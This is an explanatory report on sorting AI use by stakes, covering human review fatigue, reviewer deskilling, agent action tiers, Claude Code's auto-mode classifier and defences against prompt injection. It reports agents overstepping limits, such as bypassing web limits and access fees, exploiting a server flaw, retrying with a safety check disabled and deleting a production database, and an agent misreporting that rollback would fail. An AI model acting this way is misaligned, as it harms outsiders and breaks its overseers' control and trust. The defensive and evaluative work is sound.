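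Some evidence from real practice points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped with referrals to specialists. The researchers tried to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors who had the chatbot evidently didn't copy its output wholesale. The trial provides less evidence of how they would have handled a plausible mistake, which is what a high tier relies on them to do.

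*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This is a problem for tiering because high-stakes work is often hard to verify. A manager who approves an AI's assessment of a complicated benefits claim, for example, may have to take most of it on trust. Explanations from the AI don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

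### Approving an agent's requests

People who use AI agents to write software can face dozens or hundreds of review decisions in a day. Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users approved 93% of requests. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

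Most commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

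Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would become the default, so a poor human score helped its case. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline over a session, because testers who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach 50 of them. Still, even the early figure is very low for a safeguard.

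Users examine some other requests much more closely. When Claude presents a plan for a piece of work, they reject it 39% of the time. Many of these rejections probably concern taste or design rather than safety, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger, but it does suggest that they read the plans. There are fewer plans than commands, and a plan is written in ordinary language while the user still has a choice to make.

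Experience changes how people supervise an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

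Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether users stepped in before anything went wrong. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but an interruption after the agent has deleted a database is too late to prevent the deletion.

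The same study found less human involvement in more complex work. For agents built by Anthropic's business customers, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Complexity isn't the same as stakes, and Anthropic can't see checks customers make elsewhere. Still, a scheme that requires close review of complex work has to overcome this tendency, because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

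### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Tiering depends on experts staying good at the hard cases after AI has taken over the easy ones. Radiologists, lawyers and programmers learn partly by doing routine work, and tiering leaves them less of it. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read about 2,800 if their workload fell by the same proportion as the total did in MASAI.

The most widely discussed evidence of lost skill is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the screen, and afterwards used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the tool arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of them in the three months before, and in 22.4%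 in the three months after.

One possible explanation is that doctors who get used to the highlighting search less actively. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier finding that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when they use such a tool.

But the Polish study was observational. It compared two periods, so other changes between them, such as a different mix of patients, could also explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies after adopting the tool, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. The doctors were all experienced, and three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

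Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
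| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the tool, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they had it. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem to. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the tool had been removed. Doctors may search less actively while they have the tool and recover once they can't rely on it. The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a real loss. For experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

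A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues also discuss, found that doctors' unaided detection of adenomas didn't decline after AI arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But over three years, ordinary practice could have improved detection enough to hide a loss caused by the tool.

Together, these studies make loss of skill a reasonable worry but don't establish it. They also don't quite test the effect of tiering. The doctors performed the same kind of examination with and without AI, whereas under tiering a junior lawyer might stop drafting simple contracts and later have to review complicated ones. A study of experienced doctors can't show what happens to people who never learned to do the simpler work.

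### What a useful review needs

A reviewer needs both few items and enough time for each, because anyone can get through more items by rushing. A policy that defines "high-stakes" too broadly can leave the reviewer in the opening example with 240 outputs a day again. An organisation can prevent this by working out how many careful reviews each person can do and limiting high-stakes AI use accordingly. If staff want to use AI more than that, the organisation has to train more reviewers or allow AI for fewer high-stakes tasks. Some decisions can't wait for a careful review, which is why the FDA won't exempt software for time-critical decisions.

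The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the AI. If two people each miss 30% of errors independently, together they miss 9%. If both start from the same AI summary, they may miss the same 30%, and then the second review catches no additional errors. MASAI's radiologists had the original images and were told to finish their own reading before they saw the AI's marks. A recruiter could read some applications before seeing the summaries, and a doctor could write down the important points of a consultation before opening the scribe's note. This takes longer, so it is realistic only when there are few items.

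Feedback on misses is the hardest condition to meet, because reviewers seldom hear about the errors they let through. In MASAI, the advantage in cancer detection rose from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI, partly by seeing what further tests showed in the women they called back. That feedback didn't include the cancers they had missed, some of which came to light up to two years later. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* recommends giving doctors a way to report polyps the AI misses, as long as reporting adds little to their workload.

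Most offices have no equivalent of a cancer registry, but a manager could plant known errors in some of the outputs, as Anthropic did with its testers. The manager would then tell reviewers which ones they missed and remove any that remain before passing the outputs on. With 100 planted errors, an organisation can estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. The errors have to resemble real ones, including omissions, or reviewers will learn to recognise the planted ones.

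The result should affect what the tier permits. If reviewers catch 90% of realistic errors, their approval is worth waiting for. If they catch 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, or a third, as doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients did, the organisation should judge the use almost as if nobody reviewed it. It could then give reviewers fewer items, block the most dangerous outputs automatically, or leave the task to people.

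## Sorting the actions of AI agents by stakes

A user who gives an AI agent a job approves the goal, and the agent chooses the steps. Anthropic describes a case from its internal records in which someone asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same software. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anyone sorting the request by stakes beforehand would probably have rated it low.

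An agent doing a single job may take 100 actions that nobody listed in advance. If one action in 1,000 does serious damage, the job has about a 10% chance of causing serious damage.

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that no method can check every possible agent in advance for forbidden actions. The proof uses an agent told to run some computer program internally and delete everything if the program ever finishes. A checker that could tell whether any such agent is safe could also tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. Software can still block the deletion when the agent attempts it, because that requires no prediction.

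### Four things to classify

An organisation can assign a stakes level to the deployed agent, the task a user gives it, the whole session in which it works on that task, or each tool call (a single action it takes through a piece of software).

| Unit | What the tier reflects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The tools, data and credentials the agent has | What it does with them on a given day |
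| Task | What the user asked for | Steps that the agent adds |
| Session | Totals, such as the number of emails sent | A single disastrous action |
| Tool call | One action and its details | Hidden effects, and actions that are harmful only together |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) classifies each deployment of an agent, which includes the model, its tools, credentials and settings, and the person accountable for it. It doesn't accept a vendor's rating of the product alone, because the same agent poses a different risk with read-only access to a test system than with access to a bank's live systems.

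Some banks have too many agents to assess one at a time. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a single platform. Hsu and colleagues would assess such a platform as a whole and require its software to cap what any agent built on it can do. The cap limits the worst case, but a supervisor still needs a way to choose which of the day's actions to look at.

Session limits can catch an agent that does too much of something harmless. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that counts how many tool calls an agent makes, how many of those calls change something, and how much text the agent processes. Each count has a threshold that 95% of harmless past runs of similar tasks stayed under. An agent that crosses a threshold has to reconsider its next action. If the user sets a limit of three emails, for example, the monitor blocks the fourth.

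On the hardest of four test sets, the monitor reduced the success rate of attacks through planted instructions from 38.7% to 16.5%. But it counts deleting a database the same as renaming a file. Its thresholds also rise by half after each pause, so a threshold that starts at 10 changes reaches about 50 after four pauses.

### Four levels of tool call

Classifying each call seems the most precise option. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, uses four levels for an agent that handles calendars, email and files:

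| Level | Kind of action | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads without changing anything | Search the calendar |
| R1 | Makes a small change that is easy to undo | Save a draft email, rename one's own file |
| R2 | Affects outsiders, money or privacy | Send the email, share a file with an outsider |
| R3 | Destroys something or is hard to reverse | Permanently delete a file, delete emails in bulk |

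The level depends on both the tool and its arguments (the details the agent fills in). For example, looking up one record may be R0, while exporting the whole database with the same tool is R2 or R3. A rule that allows the "read records" tool without checking the arguments would permit both.

Younesi's system uses the levels to decide when a small AI model should hand an action to a larger one. It estimates the chance that the small model's proposed action is wrong. If the chance is low, the action goes ahead. If it is moderate, the small model tries again, and if it is high, the larger model takes over. The cut-offs are stricter at riskier levels, so each decision depends on both *p*, the chance of an error, and *L*, the harm it would do.

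The experiment didn't show that the levels help. With the larger model handling the same share of actions, the system completed 82.7% of 52 test tasks whether or not it used the levels. Wrong actions at R2 or above fell from three to two with the levels, which could easily be chance. The test also contained no R3 actions, which are the ones that matter most. Younesi calls the levels research annotations and doesn't claim they guarantee safety.

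### Twelve classes of action in finance

Hsu and colleagues propose a finer scale for banks, in a working draft from September 2026. They grade twelve classes of action mainly by reversibility:

| Reversibility | Classes of action |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | Read, analyse |
| Fully reversible | Draft something for a person, recommend |
| Reversible | Write to internal records |
| Semi-reversible | Commit internally, such as closing a case |
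| Partially reversible | Make a limited transaction, such as blocking a card |
| Hard to reverse | Contact customers or other outsiders |
| Irreversible | Move funds, file with a regulator, change access or infrastructure |
| Amplifying | Create other agents or give them credentials |

For each deployment, the bank lists the classes of actions it permits and those it prohibits. It can enforce the list through its existing access controls, for instance by letting an agent draft a wire transfer but giving it no credentials to send one. Judging by actions alone, Hsu and colleagues consider a fully autonomous agent that only reads less risky than an assistant that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval.

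The classes don't account for the size of an action. A $50 payment and a $50 million payment both move funds, so the bank also needs transaction caps, which the framework lists among its controls. The framework records human supervision separately, on a five-step autonomy scale based on what people actually do. If the logs show that staff approve everything by reflex, the agent is rated as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

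### A framework in which the average never matters

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, classify whole agents rather than individual actions. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity, memory and the number of people it could affect. An agent goes in the high tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or is fully autonomous. Australia's assessment tool for government AI follows the same principle.

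The framework also averages the scores to help separate low risk from medium, but the average never changes the result. An agent is low-risk only if it scores 1 on everything, which makes its average 1, and a single 2 is enough for the medium tier.

The lowest tier is hard to qualify for. Liu and colleagues score seven typical kinds of agent and rate four high-risk, three medium-risk and none low-risk. Even a tool that suggests the next line of code is medium-risk, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. An organisation with limited time for checks would get little help from a scheme with nothing in its lowest tier.

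One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows how much a risk rating depends on the scorer. They describe a commerce agent that executes purchases and payments but give it 1 for action authority, which their rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". Authority to execute full transactions should score 3, which would make the agent high-risk. Instead, they rate it medium-risk, while a question-answering tool that supports decisions is high-risk because it may handle regulated data. They call the scores illustrative and acknowledge that users will interpret the rubric differently.

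### Permissions that expire

A tier can also determine how long a permission lasts. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving an agent standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to undo. It could earn this through membership of an organisation, a safety certificate or a good record. For high-stakes work, it would get access only when needed and for as long as the task takes, with human approval where appropriate. An agent that passes part of a job to another agent could pass on only the permissions needed for that part.

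This limits what a hijacked agent can do, since it usually has no dangerous permissions to misuse. The weak point is the reliance on a good record, because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Ten thousand correctly filed invoices are poor evidence that an agent can safely change a hospital's drug orders. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore prefer separate credentials for each skill, but nobody has yet tested their proposal as a whole.

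### Claude Code's automatic mode

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code classifies tool calls for many users. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The configuration for health data covered by HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still starts in manual mode.

Auto mode sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. Reading files, searching text and navigating the code need no approval. Editing files inside the project also needs no approval, because developers can review the changes and restore earlier versions. A classifier, which is a separate AI model, allows or blocks every other action, including operating system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

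Users had already changed which actions fell into each tier. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved certain commands automatically. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, so the commands they covered now go to the classifier.

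The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the files and web pages Claude has read, which might contain hostile instructions. A quick first stage clears most actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders those that the first would block. Anthropic reported these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
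|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions overreach. At these rates, both stages together would block about 8 of the 10, along with 40 harmless actions. The first stage alone would block about 9, along with 850 harmless ones. Blocking one more overreaching action would thus mean about 810 more interruptions. That is too many if the worst outcome is a messy folder, but it may be worth it to protect a company's only copy of its customer records. Anthropic has since given the classifier some rules that depend on stakes. For example, it should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks.

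In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, so a better estimate of stakes wouldn't have prevented these errors. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model rate the harm in each session from 0, for a local action that the user could fully undo, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate is encouraging for auto mode, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different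 work. The figures also leave out harm in sessions that the systems didn't flag. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When the command hides the stakes

A classifier that reads only commands can miss their effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A settings file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command removes only temporary files in one project but also removes the source code and its history in another.

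Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a "safe twin" in which the same request and command ran a harmless tool. With auto mode approving the commands, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The test used another company's agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so this figure is not the error rate of Anthropic's product.

They then replaced the classifier with their own system, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, lists what changed, and has a model compare the changes with the user's request. Harm fell to 6.9% with the same agent and judging model. In one case, a user asked for a database update whose script also dropped three tables. The list showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the system blocked the update. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part the user wanted.

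The improvement came from better information rather than more caution. The method measures an action's stakes, while other schemes rely on guesses. In a related test, an approver without the list of changes allowed harm in 17.6% of dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the matching safe tasks. With the list, the approver allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe ones.

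A trial run in a copy works only for actions whose effects stay inside the copy. An email sent to a customer, for example, can't be taken back. A hostile program could also detect the trial and behave well until the real run, a possibility Wu and colleagues didn't test.

### How permitted actions add up to harm

A series of actions can be harmful even if each one is acceptable on its own. Du and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to restart a service. One restart is routine, but a planted instruction that makes the agent restart the service repeatedly can keep it offline.

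Several agents can together do something that none of them could do alone. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest tier of any member, so a group of three medium-risk agents is still rated medium-risk even if their combined action is riskier. Hsu and colleagues would instead classify and test the combined action.

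People can also deliberately divide harmful work into parts that look innocent, as Tomašev and colleagues warn.

Auto mode deals with some combinations of actions. It treats a chain of commands as one action. Before Claude hands work to a second agent, the classifier checks the instruction. An instruction from Claude looks to the second agent like a request from the user, so without this check, a step that Claude invented could appear to have the user's approval.

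### Reading is not always harmless

Younesi puts ordinary reading at the lowest level, and Hsu and colleagues mark its reversibility as "n/a". They add in a footnote that this ignores data leaks and theft, which their scheme doesn't cover, although they record the sensitivity of an agent's data separately. But reading can lead to a disclosure that can't be undone, such as when an agent sends a customer's medical history to the wrong person.

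Permission to read information doesn't determine what an agent will do with it. As Shi and colleagues point out, an agent with access to someone's email can use the same permission to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links.

Reading can also change the agent's behaviour. A web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions, and the agent may act on them as if they came from its user. Auto mode therefore scans what Claude reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control.

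Anthropic reports an outside test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode. Most of this resistance came from the models themselves rather than auto mode, since on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The testers had also designed the attacks to work on an older model.

### Tasks whose stakes rise midway

Several of the incidents Anthropic describes began when something blocked an ordinary task. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. After a login failed, an agent began searching for other credentials. When a safety check stopped a software release, an agent tried again with the check turned off.

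In each case the original task would have been in a low or middle tier, and its stakes rose when the agent looked for another way to finish. A scheme that classifies the task only at the start can't account for this. An organisation could reclassify the next step after every refused or failed action, and lower the agent's permissions until someone has reviewed what happened. Auto mode partly does this by handing control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

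### What agents have done outside their limits

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effect.

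In one case, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I may have information regarding this case." The model left the name and contact fields empty. According to Fortune, the tip went to a Philadelphia police site and was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

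Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders better than asking the model to be more careful, but it makes the tests less realistic.

The best-known case of an agent destroying live data happened in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes, it deleted the app's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then said a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data.

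Neither company rated these tasks by stakes. The table applies the usual criteria of data and audience to each task, and Younesi's levels to each action:

| What the agent did | Likely tier of the task | Likely level of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the police a false tip | Low, as an internal test | R2, because it reached outsiders |
| Ran commands on someone else's server | Low, as an internal test or internal work | Up to R3, depending on the command |
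| Got around a token or fee to reach data | Low, for the same reason | R0, if it only read the data |
| Avoided limits on its web access | Low, for the same reason | R0, if it only read web pages |
| Deleted the production database | Medium, as software development | R3 |

Classifying each action would have flagged the tip and the deletion, which classifying the whole task would have missed. It might not have flagged the third and fourth cases, because the actions in them look like reading. The harm in those cases came from ignoring a restriction, which none of the four levels covers. An agent's permissions therefore have to specify where it may read as well as whether it may read at all.

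The database case also shows why an agent shouldn't judge whether its own actions are reversible. A system that relied on the agent's answer would have treated recoverable data as lost, and treating lost data as recoverable would be worse. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate the databases for development and live use. This lowers the stakes of the whole session, because an agent that can reach only test data can't destroy live data, even if someone misclassifies its commands.

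### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The system asks patients about their health and medication, then either renews the prescription or refers them to a doctor. The state allowed the pilot under a programme that relaxes certain rules for approved experiments.

A list of drugs mainly determined which prescriptions the AI could renew. Politico reported that the pilot covered about 190 commonly prescribed medications and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. It covered only renewals, so a clinician had already chosen each drug. Human doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication before the system could handle that class alone. The company took out malpractice insurance for the AI.

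A list of drugs is clear and easy to enforce, because software can check a name against it and nobody has to judge whether a request is "routine". But the stakes also depend on the patient. Renewing lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, is safe for most people but dangerous for someone who has become pregnant since the last prescription. The same request can have very different effects, as with the command that clears out old files, so safety depends on the system asking the right questions and getting truthful answers.

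Refusing to renew a prescription also has risks, because patients who run out of blood pressure tablets may stop taking them. A pilot that counted only wrongly renewed prescriptions would make an overcautious system look safe.

The 250 reviews are a sensible start, but they can't detect rare errors. If the doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. That might be acceptable for an antihistamine but not for a drug where one error could be fatal. The number of reviews should therefore depend on how much harm an error could do, but the pilot used the same number for every class.

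Doctronic's main evidence at launch was a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases. The company said its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2% of the time. Urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medication, and agreement with a doctor doesn't show that patients did well. Evaluating the pilot itself would require comparing patients' outcomes after their renewals with those of similar patients who went to a clinic.

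### A clinic's scheduling agent

A task can move quickly between tiers. In an invented example, a clinic's receptionist writes to an AI agent, "Dr Patel is ill on Thursday. Move her 20 patients to the next free slots." The agent can read the calendar and patients' messages, change appointments and send texts.

| Step | Younesi's level | What happens to the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads Thursday's calendar | R0 | The agent now has 20 patients' names |
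| Reads the reasons for the visits and recent messages | R0 | It now has health data and text written by outsiders |
| Drafts a new timetable | R1 | Nothing changes yet |
| Moves 17 routine visits and texts the patients | R2 | Patients begin to rearrange their work and travel |
| Moves a blood test three weeks for a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner | R2 | The delay could lead to a serious bleed or clot |
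| Puts a patient who mentioned chest pain on the waiting list | R1 | A possible emergency is now waiting for a free slot |
| Cancels a patient's series of hospital appointments because one clashes with the new time | R3 | The patient may lose places that took months to get |

Putting the patient with chest pain on the waiting list is the step with the highest stakes, but it is only R1 because the clinic can easily take a name off the list. The level does not account for what may happen to the patient in the meantime.

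None of the four units would catch everything. The request sounds like office work, so a task tier would let it run. If the clinic puts the whole deployment in a high tier, the receptionist has to approve 19 similar changes and may approve the warfarin patient's without checking it. The agent would not reach a session limit of 30 changes. Classifying each call would stop the agent at the hospital appointments, but only after it had moved the blood test and put the patient with chest pain on the waiting list.

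The clinic could prevent these errors without asking for more approvals. A nurse or doctor could give each appointment a latest safe date when booking it. The agent could then move visits freely up to that date, but would have to ask a nurse before moving one past it or if no date was set. The agent should send any message that mentions symptoms to a nurse before doing anything else with it. It doesn't need to cancel hospital appointments, so the clinic shouldn't give it that ability.

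The clinic could also hold the texts for half an hour so that the receptionist can look over the new timetable while every change is still easy to undo. One page listing 20 names with their old and new dates is much easier to check than 20 separate requests, and a three-week gap between the two dates for a blood test would stand out.

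## Letting a task inherit the stakes of what depends on it

When a nurse gives a blood test a latest safe date, the scheduling agent gets information that the calendar lacks: how long the test can safely wait. An organisation can add similar information to any task. To rate an AI summary of a doctor's visit, it would ask what people and software will later do with the summary, as well as what happens if the summary itself is wrong. The task then gets the highest tier that turns up:

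tier of a task = the highest among its own tier and the tiers of all tasks that rely on its output

If a summary informs a referral and the referral informs an operation, the summary and the referral both take the operation's tier. This is the most direct way to address errors that start in low-stakes tasks and reach high-stakes decisions. But almost any information can end up in an important decision, so the rule needs limits. Engineers in medical software and computer security have worked for decades on how to set them.

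### Safety classes in medical software

Many manufacturers of medical software follow IEC 62304, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, summarises its three safety classes:

- *Class A*: a software fault can't injure anyone.
- *Class B*: a fault could injure someone, but not seriously.
- *Class C*: a fault could kill or seriously injure someone.

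Manufacturers choose the class assuming that the software will fail, and they may consider safeguards outside the software. If they don't choose, the software is in Class C. Class A requires them to document requirements, system tests and release. Class B adds the architecture and more testing, and Class C adds a detailed design.

IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) also requires manufacturers to consider indirect harm, including whether misleading information from their software could lead someone to give the wrong treatment. A summary that omits a patient's allergy could cause this kind of harm.

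By default, each part of a program has the same class as the whole, and the whole can't have a lower class than its most dangerous part. Under IMDRF's 2014 grid, by contrast, a low-category module keeps its category by default, even when a high-category module depends on it.

Suppose a hospital has a machine that treats tumours with radiation. One part of the machine's software calculates the dose, and another writes a monthly report on how often the hospital used the machine. A wrong dose can kill, so the whole program is in Class C, including the part that writes the report.

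The manufacturer can lower the report writer's class by showing that the report writer can't interfere with the dose calculator. The strongest evidence is separate hardware, with a processor and memory for each part. If both run on one processor, the Johner Institute considers separation harder to defend, because a fault in one part may crash the other. To prove separation, the manufacturer has to document the connections between the parts, explain why they are harmless, and test them, for instance by feeding one part faulty data from the other.

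The dose calculator can move to a lower class only if there is a safeguard outside the software, such as hardware that cuts off the beam at a fixed limit. That hardware protects patients from an overdose, but too small a dose could let a tumour grow, so the calculator stays in Class C until something outside the software also catches doses that are too low. Adding code to check the calculator makes the machine safer, but it can't lower the class if that code is part of the same software system.

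A user's check can count as an outside safeguard, but the manufacturer has to show that the check works, usually by testing it with users. British device law requires no such proof from the maker of a scribe that only summarises. If doctors miss as many errors in summaries as they did in the experiment with drafted replies to patients, their review would be a poor reason to lower a summary's class.

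IEC 62304 doesn't apply to such a scribe, because the current version covers only medical devices. The planned second edition would cover health software in general, including software for "the delivery of care". The Johner Institute reports that the 2025 draft drew almost 1,500 comments, so publication may not come until 2029. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the new edition would also merge Classes B and C, leaving two levels. Members of a German standards committee are discussing how manufacturers could restore the distinction between B and C within the upper level.

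EU medical device law has a similar inheritance rule. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) analyses a chatbot for stroke survivors that answers health questions, collects questionnaires about recovery and reminds patients to follow medical advice. If one function falls in a higher risk class, the whole chatbot does too, but splitting the product into modules can confine the stricter rules to that function.

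### When everything inherits the top tier

Information spreads much more freely in an office than in a radiation machine. Suppose that 12% of tasks are high-stakes, as in Shao and colleagues' sample, and that later tasks draw on earlier outputs at random. If five later tasks use an output, the chance that at least one of them is high-stakes is 1 − 0.88⁵, or 47%. With ten uses it is 72%, and with twenty it is 92%. These figures count only direct uses, and including indirect ones would raise them.

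At ten uses per output, about three-quarters of all tasks would be in the top tier. The reviewer in the earlier example, with 240 outputs a day, would have to check about 181 of them and would have just over two and a half minutes for each, instead of more than 16. An organisation that applied the rule without limits would lose most of the benefit of tiering, and the review of its most dangerous tasks would get worse.

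The Johner Institute accepts a similar outcome in medical software. It advises manufacturers to develop everything to the Class C standard, because competent developers write a detailed design anyway and arguing over the class can take more time than a lower class would save. That is reasonable for documentation, which takes a manufacturer a few extra days, but the reasoning doesn't apply to expert review, where time spent on one output leaves less for the others.

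A less drastic rule would weigh each later use by how likely it is, as the earlier calculation for the missing allergy did. This keeps most tasks out of the top tier, but it requires an estimate for every step, and in the allergy example reasonable guesses gave very different totals.

### Biba's rules for trusted and untrusted data

Another approach leaves the low-tier task where it is and controls where its output can go. In 1977 the computer scientist Kenneth Biba proposed giving every program and every piece of data an integrity level, which reflects how far people can trust it. His strict version has two main rules:

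1. A program may not read data that is less trusted than the program itself.
2. A program may not change data that is more trusted than the program itself.

The first rule keeps a payroll program from using figures that an anonymous visitor typed into a web form. The second keeps the web form from overwriting the payroll records. Together they stop bad data from moving up, whether it comes from an attack or a mistake.

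A hospital couldn't apply the strict version to an AI scribe. If prescribing is highly trusted work and an AI summary is less trusted, the prescriber isn't allowed to read the summary, and the hospital has no reason to produce it. Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read less trusted data but then drops to the level of that data. A prescribing program that opened one email from a patient would lose its trusted status for the rest of the day. This rule moves programs towards the bottom level, whereas inherited stakes move tasks towards the top tier, but both can end with everything in one group.

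Most practical systems therefore need a controlled way for data to move up a level. A person or trusted program checks the data and raises its level, so the protection can be no more reliable than that check.

### Tracking the sources of an agent's data

AI agents are hard to fit into Biba's scheme because a language model reads instructions and data as a single stream of text. Once an agent has opened a hostile web page, nobody can easily tell which of its later actions the page influenced.

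CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, deals with this by splitting the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads emails, files and web pages, but has no tools and can only return pieces of information, such as an address or a date. The software that runs the program records where each piece came from and checks it against a policy before every action.

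Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the person named in the meeting notes. An attacker who has edited the notes can change the name, but can't add a step that also sends the user's passwords, because the program was complete before any model read the notes. The software also records that the recipient's address came from the notes, so it can block the email or ask the user first.

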